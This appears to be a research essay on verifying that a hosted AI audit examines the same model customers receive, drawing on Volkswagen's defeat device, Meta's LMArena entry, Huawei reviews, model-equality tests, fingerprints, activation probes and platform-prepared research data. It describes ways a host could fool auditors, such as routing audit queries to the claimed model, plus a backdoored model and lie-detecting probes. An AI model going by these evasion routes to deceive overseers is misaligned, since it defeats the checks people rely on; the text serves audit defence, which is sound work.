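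The laboratory test was easy to distinguish from ordinary driving because the car stood on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the vehicle stays in place. Automotive Fleet's report on the criminal charges described software that detected the difference and chose the car's mode accordingly.

Independent researchers found the discrepancy by measuring cars in use. In 2014, a team from West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation questioned how much the cars emitted on the road. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration intended to run only during certification tests.

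Volkswagen almost certainly meant to deceive regulators. According to the US Department of Justice, the company pleaded guilty in 2017 to charges that included misleading regulators and destroying documents. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

The Volkswagen emissions case weakens one reassurance about AI audits, that swapping in a different model would involve too many people to stay secret. Prosecutors alleged that employees had aired disagreements about the project at a meeting, yet the affected cars span several model years. Large penalties eventually followed, but the prospect of them didn't prevent the fraud.

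The Volkswagen case also shows the value of testing a product where people use it. An auditor could buy access to a model as an ordinary customer and compare its answers with those from the official audit, though this comparison has statistical difficulties of its own. It wouldn't work for a model that the developer uses only internally, because such a model has no customers. Volkswagen's switch was inside every car, where a skilled enough investigator could find it, but an AI host could put the switch in the system that routes requests to its servers and leave nothing unusual in either model.

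### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. The announcement cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. That score put the entry second on the leaderboard.

The LMArena score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version", but a reader could easily have assumed that the score was for the downloadable model. After users noticed the difference, LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

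A Meta spokeswoman replied that the company experiments with all kinds of custom variants and that this one was a chat-optimised version that also did well on LMArena. A Meta executive separately denied that the company had trained its models on test sets. The spokeswoman's reply is consistent with the known facts, since companies do try many variants and Meta had not hidden the label. But her reply only explains why the variant existed and doesn't address the complaint that its score appeared in the publicity for another model.

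LMArena was a public leaderboard, not an audit, and Meta didn't host the voting. The votes may have been genuine, but counting them honestly couldn't correct the earlier error in choosing which model to enter. The case is a useful warning to auditors who put all their effort into protecting the calculation.

People found the discrepancy because they could download the released model and see that it behaved differently from the version on LMArena, which could then rank both under the same conditions. If Meta had kept the weights private and served the tuned version only to LMArena, the difference would have been much harder to establish. The case also shows that accurate disclosure can fail, because a configuration named in a small caption does not help someone who sees only the score.

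### What "the same model" should mean

An auditor could limit her conclusion to the exact weights, numerical format, instructions and safeguards she tested. This rule is clear, but many developers change some part of a deployed system every few weeks or even days. If a developer updated its system weekly, an auditor working to the Huawei centre's target of one evaluation every two years would test about one update in a hundred.

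Freezing the system until the next audit would delay updates that fix dangerous faults. But fixes can also introduce faults. The Oversight Board reported that in 2019 the Huawei centre found critical weaknesses in broadband equipment, and that Huawei's repair included a command that switched off other protective checks. A developer could similarly introduce one weakness in a model while patching another, so auditors can't assume their earlier conclusion still holds just because an update was meant to improve safety.

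A developer may have several current versions of a model. The NCSC expected Huawei to give all British operators the same release, so that the evaluation centre would need to examine it only once. In 2019 four operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station. Huawei said that they came from a single product line, but the patches were so large that the centre had to analyse each operator's code separately. AI developers likewise give different customers models with different safeguards, instructions and fine-tuning. An auditor can infer very little from a shared product name about how similar these models are.

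Customers also choose when to upgrade. One British operator installed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation, expecting to move to the next version once the centre had assessed it. By the 2018 report, the operator had still not moved to a version the centre could evaluate. Similarly, an audit of the newest model may provide no information about the older one a business has built into its software.

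A more practical definition would allow changes that don't materially affect the audit's conclusion. If an audit found that an agent took unsafe actions in 2% of tasks, a later version might count as the same for that purpose as long as its rate stayed below, say, 3%. That version might still count as different for an audit of political bias. This definition ties identity to a claim that someone cares about, but it requires new tests, and the result depends heavily on what the new version is compared with.

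Suppose a model produces an average of 20 unsafe cases in 1,000 tasks, and each weekly update multiplies that rate by 1.02. The first update would raise the average to 20.4. Chance alone commonly moves such a count by four or five, so a developer that compared each version only with its predecessor could report no significant change all year. After 52 updates, however, the average would be about 56, nearly three times the original. Comparing every version with the one the auditor tested would avoid this problem.

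The NCSC's expectation for Huawei's software is a reasonable middle course. The NCSC wanted the code in Banbury to be easy to link to the products in use, and any differences to be easy to explain. For an AI audit, this would mean a report that identifies the weights and configuration tested, and a record of every later change and of the versions that different customers receive. The auditor could then say in advance which changes would require a new test, such as any retraining or weakening of the safeguards.

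If the developer alone decides whether a change belongs on that list, it can call an awkward update minor. The auditor may then never learn that there was anything to dispute.

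## Detecting a substituted model from its outputs and activations

An auditor who suspects an undisclosed change can look for signs of it in the model's answers. A language model picks its words partly at random, so one odd answer proves nothing. But every model is more likely to give some answers than others, and this pattern shows up over many answers. The auditor therefore collects answers from both the service and a reference model, which is a trusted copy or record of the claimed model, and tests whether the same model could have produced both sets.

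### Comparing two sets of answers

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the service. The null hypothesis, which the auditor keeps unless the evidence goes against it, is that P = Q on the prompts she cares about. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the distance between P and Q with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

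MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

p and p′ are two answers from the reference model, and q and q′ are two answers from the service, all to the same prompt. E means the average over many answers, and k is a score for how similar two answers are. The formula adds the similarity among the reference model's answers to the similarity among the service's answers, then subtracts twice the similarity between the two groups. If both groups come from the same model, the result is zero. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple k that counts the positions where two answers have the same token, meaning a word or part of a word.

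Suppose a prompt asks for a digit. The reference model answers 7 70% of the time and 3 otherwise, while the service answers 7 and 3 equally often. Let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise, so that its mean is the probability of a match. That probability is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 for two reference answers, 0.5 for two service answers, and 0.5 for one answer from each. The MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08.

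Samples from identical models also differ slightly by chance. To allow for this, the auditor can pool all the answers and repeatedly relabel them at random as "reference" or "service", recalculating the MMD each time. If the MMD under the original labels is higher than 95% of the shuffled values, she rejects the null hypothesis, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked. A watermark biases a model's word choice so that someone can later recognise its text. The test had much less power to distinguish 16-bit copies from 32-bit originals. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through the training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts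 came from Wikipedia.

Swapping in a completely different model was the easiest change to detect. The test detected every such swap except some within Meta's Llama family. It had 75% power to distinguish the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-parameter version, so an auditor using the same number of answers would miss a replacement about one-ninth the size in a quarter of her tests.

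In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of a Llama model gave answers that differed from those of the published weights about as much as answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

The test shows that two distributions differ but not why. The eleven services could have compressed the model, set it up incorrectly or changed how it samples words, and only two of the nine companies had disclosed an optimisation that would alter the model's answers. The size of the difference is also an imperfect guide to its importance, since on coding problems the MMD between two versions correlated only moderately with the gap in their accuracy.

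### Fingerprints

An equality test checks whether a service matches one claimed model, whereas a fingerprint can also help identify which model is really answering. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a fingerprinting system that prompts models for random digits, numbers and short strings. Models give biased answers to these prompts, and the biases differ between models. IRIS learns these biases from known models and then checks for them in the suspected service's replies.

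It can also handle a service that substitutes only some of its answers. If R is the cheaper model and ε is the share of requests that go to it, customers receive answers from the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

When 30% of requests went to another model, IRIS detected the substitution in 85% of trials on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that IRIS could already separate well. Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of endpoints failed a fingerprint check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

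However, IRIS also detects differences that don't involve fraud. It flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to real differences in compression and low-level software. An auditor who treated every mismatch as a substitution would accuse many providers of fraud.

### Honest changes that look like substitution

False accusations are a particular problem for coding agents, the models that write and edit software for customers. The provider may legitimately change the system prompt, the sampling settings or whether the model reasons at length before answering. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) set up an honest service for the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations and ran six published tests on it. Every test wrongly flagged it as a substituted model in at least one configuration. With reasoning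 switched off, three of the tests, including IRIS and the one by Gao and colleagues, flagged it every time.

More evidence led to more false accusations when Lu and colleagues compared open-weight models only with their default configuration. Using their own measures of the agent's behaviour, they found that the average false accusation rate rose from 23.7% with one batch of coding tasks to 37.0% with four. The test's null hypothesis is that the service runs the claimed model in its default configuration. When the provider has changed a setting, that hypothesis is false, and a larger sample makes it easier to reject.

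An auditor could tolerate larger differences, and Lu and colleagues tried the smallest tolerance that cleared every honest configuration. At that setting, the test detected none of three modified versions of Qwen, and across all substitutes it detected the substitution in only about a quarter of audits. Some honest configurations differed more from the default than the modified versions did, so no single threshold could accept those configurations and reject the modified versions.

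One of the modified versions had been edited to stop refusing requests. It may behave much like the original on ordinary coding tasks, but a safety auditor would consider it a very different system. Even after Lu and colleagues recalibrated the MMD test to allow for all nine configurations, the test did worse than chance at separating this version from the honest ones.

*CertClaim* addresses this by making the permitted configurations part of the provider's claim. The auditor collects answers from the claimed model in each permitted configuration and rejects the claim only if no single configuration explains all her evidence. If she let each kind of evidence match a different configuration, a substitute could pass by resembling one in its coding style and another in its random numbers. Across eight claimed models, this method kept false accusations within the 5% limit and distinguished substitutes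 from the claimed models far better than the earlier tests did.

A developer that hosts its own audit would probably write the list of acceptable configurations. A long enough list could cover almost any substitute, so the auditor should accept a configuration only if her safety conclusion also applies to it.

### One substituted answer in a hundred

The choice of prompts can matter more than their number. *Trust from afar* reports experiments on variants of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A service that switched between models passed challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. Another variant had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. It passed every ordinary set of prompts but failed on a single query designed with the trigger in mind. An auditor who did not know what the trigger might be could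 not count on finding the backdoor so quickly.

When the provider substitutes only a small share of answers, the number of queries matters again. If a service sends a random 1% of requests to a cheaper model, the chance that at least one of 300 queries goes to that model is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the service diverted 0.1% of requests, the auditor would need about 3,000 queries for the same chance.

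She also has to recognise the substituted answer. Suppose a pattern appears in half of the cheaper model's answers but also in 5% of the real model's. In 300 answers, she would expect to see the pattern 15 times from a service that always uses the real model and about 16 times from one that diverts 1% of requests. Chance alone commonly moves the count by four. She would need about 26,000 queries to tell the two services apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

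Zhang and colleagues find that if the substitute model behaves distinctively enough, the effort needed to detect it is roughly inversely proportional to the share of requests diverted to it. They note that earlier theoretical work treated very low substitution rates as a reason to rely on trusted hardware instead.

This arithmetic assumes that the service diverts requests regardless of who sent them. In a hosted audit, the developer knows which queries are the auditor's and can send them all to the claimed model. If it does, none of her 300 queries will reach the substitute, however many of the customers' queries do, and sending more would not help.

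*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes random checks on a provider's computation, which depend on the same assumption. If the provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks a random 1% of all blocks, she has nearly a two-thirds chance of catching it. This holds only if the provider doesn't know her strategy when it tampers. An auditor who sends all her code to the host in advance gives up that secrecy.

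*Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out model switching during an audit. It proposes adding a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The provider would first publish a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the model file's content without revealing it. The proof would then show that each response came from the committed model.

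According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), full proofs of this kind cover a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. The software that runs in practice can give slightly different results, and when it does, an honest provider cannot produce a proof. Even a working proof would apply only to the responses it came with. If the developer proved its answers to the auditor but not its answers to customers, the auditor still wouldn't know which model customers were getting.

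### When there is no reference copy

Gao and colleagues could test other companies' Llama services because Meta had published the weights. Outsiders usually don't have the weights of a closed model, and for these models Lu and colleagues used the developer's own endpoint as the reference. This makes sense for checking a reseller, which claims to offer the same model as the developer. It is circular when the developer is under suspicion, because the reference comes from the developer too.

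The auditor could also compare the current answers from the developer's service with its past answers, which Gao and colleagues suggest as a way to detect changes over time. If the answers differ, she will know that the system has changed, but not whether the old or the new version matches the developer's claims.

In a hosted audit, the audited model itself can also serve as a reference. The auditor could send the same prompts through the official audit and through a customer account that the developer has not linked to her, as the Volkswagen case suggested, and compare the answers with an equality test. She would not need the weights. This is probably the most useful role for an equality test in a hosted audit, because she needs to know whether customers receive the model she examined.

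She would have to plan for this comparison in the audit terms, because it requires raw answers from both sides, and a developer that controls what data leaves its premises could refuse to release its own. If the main audit uses a version without safeguards, she should also ask for one batch of answers from the configuration customers use. Otherwise she would expect the answers to differ anyway and would learn little from a difference.

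A comparison on ordinary prompts might also miss the behaviour being audited. Suppose the audited agent takes unsafe actions in 1% of tasks and the customers' version does so in 2%. The auditor would need to run about 2,300 tasks on each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference from the counts alone, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A customer account that submitted thousands of risky tasks might well attract attention.

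Larger gaps are easier to find. A LessWrong post, *the name is not the model*, reports sending the same 100 harmful requests to a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro through two routes in the same week. Independent graders judged one route's answers harmful on 57% of the requests and the other's on 12%. The gap remained when both routes returned the same version string. A safety filter or hidden instructions on one route could produce such a gap even if the weights were identical, but an auditor who tested only the safer route would have badly underestimated how often the other gave harmful answers.

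The auditor can also plant evidence before the model goes into service. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SUMMARK, a system that does this by marking the short summaries of reasoning some services show beside their answers. The auditor uses a secret key to choose a set of words for each model, then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. The marking leaves the answer itself largely unaffected. The auditor later counts the chosen words in a published summary and compares the total with what she would expect from that model. If the total is too low, a different model probably wrote the summary.

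SUMMARK reliably detected changes of model family or size, but it requires the developer's cooperation and treats a compressed copy as the same model. It also checks only the summary, so if a different system writes the answer, a correct mark does not show where the answer came from. A developer under audit would normally control both systems.

### What activations add

With white-box access, the auditor can examine both a model's answer and the activations that led to it. She usually needs the host's help to see the activations, because the public interfaces of most widely deployed models provide at most the probabilities of output tokens (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026, *Surrogate Fidelity*).

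Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much this access helps against a dishonest developer. They trained 1,500 small classifiers that each turned five numbers into a yes or a no. When the auditor asked about one input, the simulated developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input. This decoy input was close to the original and produced a similar level of confidence but the opposite answer. The researchers then tested whether a separate neural network, called a probe, could tell honest responses from dishonest ones.

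Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher dishonesty score to a random dishonest response than to a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives averages over different probe sizes and amounts of data.

| What the auditor can see | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|
| The yes-or-no answer only | Starts at about 0.50 |
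| Also the raw score behind the answer | Adds 0.08 |
| Also the last hidden layer | Adds 0.06 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | Adds almost nothing |
| Also the first hidden layer | Adds 0.05 |

The answer alone was useless because a yes looks the same whichever input produced it. The first hidden layer is closest to the input and plausibly keeps information about it that later layers have lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but had little effect beyond that. Larger probes rarely helped. Even with every layer, the average score was only about 0.69, so a probe would still rank an honest response as the more suspicious one in roughly three out of ten comparisons.

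The value of deeper access also depended on how carefully the simulated developer cheated. In a variant of the experiment, Goyal and colleagues chose the nearest decoy with the opposite answer, without matching its confidence. These decoys tended to be borderline cases with raw scores near zero, and access to the raw score was enough for almost perfect detection.

These numbers may not apply to large models. A classifier with five inputs is far simpler than a model that reads and writes long documents. The probes were also trained on about 1,050 other classifiers with known examples of honest and dishonest responses, and nobody could train that many frontier models for an audit.

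The same paper includes an experiment using probes to detect lies in language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the benefit of white-box access in this experiment came from the layer closest to the output. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. Goyal and colleagues caution that their three tasks do not represent all audits.

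A bigger limitation for detecting substitution is that the simulated developer ran the correct model on the wrong input. The probe could succeed by detecting a mismatch between the activations and the question. A substituted model would have processed the real question, so there would be no such mismatch. The experiment is good evidence that internal access makes some false answers harder to pass off, but it doesn't show that this kind of probe would detect a different model.

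### Tying activations to the deployed model

To recognise a model from its activations, the auditor needs to know what they should look like. If she holds a trusted copy of the weights, she can run the same input through it and compare the results, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. Without such a copy, she can't rule out that the activations the host gave her came from another model.

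Some methods try to link each answer to the model that produced it. In *SVIP* (2024), which deals with open-source models, the provider returns a compressed form of the model's hidden representations with each answer. The customer runs a verification function on this compressed form to check whether it came from the specified model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider first commits to a model. After the provider answers a query and sends the first part of a proof, the verifier issues a random challenge and uses the provider's reply to check whether the committed model produced the answer.

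Hardware could provide a similar link. Tinfoil (2026), a confidential computing vendor, used protected hardware to run software that records activations. The hardware signs a statement about which software is running, so an auditor and a developer can agree on what the software computed even if they do not trust each other.

These methods can link the activations to a particular model, but the auditor must still establish that customers use the same model. A developer could prove that every activation in the audit came from the committed weights and still serve customers a model with different weights. To check for this, the auditor would need matching evidence from the public service, such as proofs that refer to the same commitment.

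### Manipulation-proof auditing

Another line of research tries to choose audit questions so that a developer cannot later change its model without changing some of its answers. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) traces this idea to Yan and Zhang (2022), who studied audits of whether a model treats different groups fairly. They wanted to prevent a platform from switching after the audit to an unfair model that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. To make guarantees possible, they assumed that the platform declares its hypothesis class, the set of possible models to which its own belongs.

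The declaration helps because it lets the auditor infer many decisions from a few. Suppose a bank declares that it approves every loan applicant whose income is above a fixed threshold. If it rejects someone who earns £40,000 and approves someone who earns £40,100, the auditor knows how it must treat almost everyone else. The bank can then move the threshold only by less than £100 without contradicting either answer.

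Now suppose the bank can use any rule. It has 1,000 applicants, 500 from each of two groups, and the auditor checks 50 from each. The bank approves 25 of the 50 in each group, so the audit finds no difference. The bank could then approve all 450 remaining applicants from the first group and reject all 450 from the second. Its overall approval rates would be 95% and 5%, even though every answer it gave the auditor was true.

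Large AI models have high capacity, meaning they are flexible enough to fit a very wide range of patterns. Godinot and co-authors found in 2024 that manipulation-proof auditing cannot be efficient for such models. According to Le Merrer and Tredan, a high-capacity model can match the limited set of answers the auditor has seen while its operator optimises the rest for something else, such as accuracy rather than fairness. Declaring that a system is a language model with 100 billion parameters therefore rules out few of the ways it could answer other questions.

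More detailed declarations would narrow the possibilities, but Le Merrer and Tredan warn that every extra assumption gives the platform another opportunity to manipulate the audit. The second bank could claim to use a simple threshold, and an auditor who believed it would stop asking questions too soon. Le Merrer and Tredan therefore want auditors to assume as little as possible and to have an outside way to check any assumptions they make, such as a legal power to inspect data on the platform's servers.

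## When a platform prepares the data for studies of itself

Even an auditor who has been given the right model depends on the developer for records of how it behaves when customers use it. Academics depended on social media companies in a similar way in three projects between 2018 and 2023, each of which studied a platform using data that its owner had chosen and prepared. In two of the projects, a problem came to light that the researchers' own methods had not revealed. None of the three was a formal audit, but in each the company that prepared the data had a stake in the results.

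### Half of Facebook's American users

In 2018, after a scandal over how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, Facebook agreed to share data with a consortium of academics called Social Science One. The dataset it released in 2020 covered more than 38 million web addresses (URLs) shared on Facebook between January 2017 and July 2019. For each URL, the dataset gave the number of users who had viewed, clicked or shared it, broken down by country, age, political leaning and other categories. One row might give a URL's figures for conservative American women aged 18 to 24 in January 2018. The table had more than 10 trillion cells.

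Facebook altered the data in two ways to protect users and told researchers about both. It added random noise to the counts using differential privacy, which makes it very hard to learn anything about one person from the totals. The noise largely cancels out when researchers add up many rows. Facebook also left out URLs that fewer than about 100 people had shared publicly, because a rarely shared link might lead to somebody's private photo album. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Research note*, tested whether this threshold was as harmless as the noise.

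Allen and colleagues compared Facebook's dataset with data that Facebook had not prepared. The research company Nielsen records the desktop browsing of a representative panel of Americans, and they took a random sample of 1,000 links that panel members had clicked on Facebook in December 2018. Only 2.5% of these clicks led to fake news sites, compared with 10% in Facebook's dataset. When they looked up the sampled links in Facebook's dataset, they found 84% of the fake news links, but only 50% of the links to credible news and 23% of the rest.

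These match rates could explain most of the difference. Out of 1,000 clicks in the panel, about 25 went to fake news, 240 to credible news and 740 elsewhere. Removing links missing from Facebook's dataset leaves about 21, 120 and 170, so fake news accounts for 21 of 311 clicks, or 7%. Every remaining record is genuine, but a rule based on public sharing keeps a larger share of fake news clicks because people share fake news publicly more often than, say, links to shops.

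A gap remained between 7% and 10%. Other differences between Facebook's data and Nielsen's might have explained it, since only Facebook's included mobile phones. When Allen and colleagues published in July 2021, they didn't know that about half of Facebook's American users were also missing from its data.

The following month, Facebook published a report on the most widely viewed content on its platform. Engadget reported that Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, compared it with the data academics had received and found that the two didn't match. On 10 September Facebook announced that it had accidentally excluded American users with no detectable political leaning. According to The Independent, researchers had been using the data for two years.

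ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* quotes a Facebook spokeswoman who blamed a technical error "which we proactively told impacted partners about". She probably meant the partners who had not already heard about it from Giglietto. The explanation is plausible. The dataset sorted users by political leaning, so a program that skipped everyone with a blank in that column would have produced this omission, though that is only a guess about what happened.

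The direction of the error also suggests an accident. Facebook gave Allen and colleagues the corrected data, and they repeated their analysis in a 2022 addendum to the research note.

| Clicks from Facebook, December 2018 | Nielsen, all links | Facebook, original data | Facebook, corrected data | Nielsen, only links in Facebook's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 10% | 7% | 7% |
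| Credible news | 24% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Everything else | 74% | 52% | 57% | 55% |

The corrected figure for fake news matches the one Allen and colleagues had calculated from the Nielsen panel. The unexplained three points came from the missing users, who clicked on fake news less often than the others. If the missing half clicked on as many links as everyone else, about 4% of their clicks went to fake news. The threshold still overstated the share of fake news, but by a factor of about three instead of four.

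So Facebook had supplied figures that made it look worse than it was, and had been citing research based on them in its own defence. Business Insider reported that, shortly before the announcement, a spokesperson responded to a critical study by citing the report on widely viewed content and studies of the Social Science One data. Giglietto had found the error by comparing that report with the Social Science One data.

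Facebook acknowledged that the error had affected an unknown number of papers, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Megan Squire, who was on the company's apology call, counted 47 people on it and said that all of their projects were at risk. The damage probably varied widely. Anyone who had estimated how much fake news Americans clicked on would have to redo the work, but a comparison of conservatives with liberals might still be valid, because the missing users belonged to neither group.

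A researcher named Buntain told the New York Times, in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, that the academics "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data". He was surely right, but studying the dataset more carefully would probably not have been enough, because a table of half the users looks much like a table of all of them unless someone has another figure to compare it with. Allen and colleagues did study the dataset carefully and saw a trace of the omission, but they could not tell what had caused it.

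Giglietto's second source also came from Facebook. Two parts of the company had presumably prepared their figures separately, and one had made a mistake that the other hadn't. A company that wanted to deceive researchers could have made the two agree. Alice Marwick of the University of North Carolina complained to Engadget that academics couldn't verify the public report either, because they couldn't access the data behind it. The Nielsen panel was a better check in this respect because Facebook didn't control it, but the panel covered only desktop computers and a small sample of links.

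### The 2020 election study

While academics were working with the faulty data, Facebook began working much more closely with some of them. In 2020 the company, now Meta, joined a team of 17 academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Joshua Tucker of New York University and Talia Stroud of the University of Texas led the academic team. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

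In one experiment, some consenting users saw posts in their Facebook feeds newest first instead of in the order the algorithm chose. According to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), this led them to see more political and untrustworthy content and less uncivil content. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reported that changes of this kind did not sway participants' political attitudes.

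Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's official observer, attended about 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He described what he saw to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics controlled the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. They registered their designs in advance, which makes it hard to change a hypothesis later to fit the results. They took no money from Meta, although Meta paid for the research. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication.

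Meta could refuse a study on privacy or legal grounds. It also refused to let the academics invent new features and test whether these reduced polarisation, so the academics could only compare existing versions of Facebook or ask people to stop using it.

The academics never had the raw data on individual users, so Meta's researchers had to collect it and put it into a form social scientists could analyse. The academics could check the code and watch over a shared screen while a Meta researcher ran something, but they could not load the records onto their own computers and look for problems, as they would in most of their other work.

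This was partly because of the rule against pay. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to raw data. By declining to become employees, the team protected itself from suspicion that Meta had bought its conclusions, but gave up its best chance of checking the data Meta had prepared. AI auditors could face the same choice if a developer shows its records only to people on its payroll.

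Former Meta employees also told Wagner that they expected the company's researchers to answer direct questions truthfully and precisely, but thought them unlikely to volunteer information. One incident fits this description. Academics working on one paper had asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta had refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have such data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. Another group on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

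The order of publication raised a similar doubt. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. The early headlines were therefore favourable to Meta. But the experiments were also the quickest to analyse, because they didn't require merging in surveys and voter records, and the academics agreed to the order. Wagner expected at least 13 more papers after the first four. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* lists two papers from 2024.

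Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission". He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think future collaborations should copy the project. Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner agreed that they had reached their own conclusions, but objected to how much influence Meta had over the earlier stages, when the team settled which questions it could ask and what data it could use.

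The academics did win some arguments. Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, one of its executives, before the papers came out, but held back when Tucker and Stroud objected. Clegg eventually said that the studies added to the evidence that the platforms' key features alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Some of the researchers strongly disagreed with his description of their findings, Columbia Journalism Review reported, as did Wagner and officials at *Science*. They could object in public because they had seen the results, but nobody on the outside team could have objected in the same way to an error in the raw data.

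### Emergency changes to the feed

The feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Guess and co-authors reported in *Science* that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Readers could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

However, Meta had changed the algorithm during the experiment. Around the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, which the paper did not report. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimated the effect of these measures with the Social Science One dataset. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than at other times in the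 year around the experiment. They concluded that a considerable part of the published difference might be due to the emergency measures.

A rough calculation suggests that the normal algorithm would still reduce untrustworthy content compared with the chronological feed, but by about 32% rather than the 40.9% the paper reported. The period of lower views covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the algorithm's feed normally scored 100 for untrustworthy content and scored 76 on those 51 days, its average over the experiment was about 87. If that average was 40.9% below the chronological feed's score, the chronological feed scored about 146, and the normal algorithm's 100 is about 32% below that.

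The calculation treats two different measures as the same. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting, while the experiment counted posts by users with two or more reports against them. Election misinformation may also have surged at the same time, which would affect the comparison. A fall in views that coincides with the emergency measures doesn't prove that the measures caused it.

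*Science* published the criticism in September 2024 with a response from the original authors. They had already cautioned in their paper that the results might have been different under another ranking system. This was a reasonable warning about other algorithms, but readers could not have learned from it that the algorithm under study had changed partway through.

Wagner told the editor-in-chief of *Science* that Facebook had disclosed the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. Meta said that it had been forthcoming. If both are right, nobody hid the changes, yet the paper didn't mention them despite pre-registration, code checks, peer review and hundreds of hours of independent observation. These safeguards all applied to what the researchers did. Pre-registering an analysis, for example, doesn't prevent the platform from changing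 its algorithm.

Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could conceivably improve its algorithm while it knows researchers are studying it. There is no evidence that Meta did this. It had an obvious reason to act after a disputed election, and most people would have wanted it to. An auditor would face the same problem if an AI developer tightened its filters during an audit in response to a real attack, because she would be measuring an unusual period without knowing it.

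As with the missing users, a second dataset revealed the problem. It came from Meta and had the 100-share threshold, but Meta had released it for general research and did not oversee or review this study. The same check may not be possible again. When Bagchi and colleagues wrote, Facebook had not updated the dataset since 2022, so nobody could have used it in the same way to check a study of the 2024 election.

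Some critics doubt that better checks would be enough. According to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website, *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, a scholar named Munger considers the election project the best work of its kind. But he thinks that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such studies, and that regulators should instead make the companies measure and disclose their own effects. That would produce more information, but the companies would still prepare the data.

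### LinkedIn and Dailymotion

The third project, a pilot by the Christchurch Call, used a code-to-data system. The Call is an alliance of governments and technology companies formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. It wanted to let independent researchers study how recommendation algorithms spread extremist material. According to the UK government's *OpenMined*, by November 2023 the pilot had installed PySyft, OpenMined's library, at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, and four outside researchers had sent queries to both companies.

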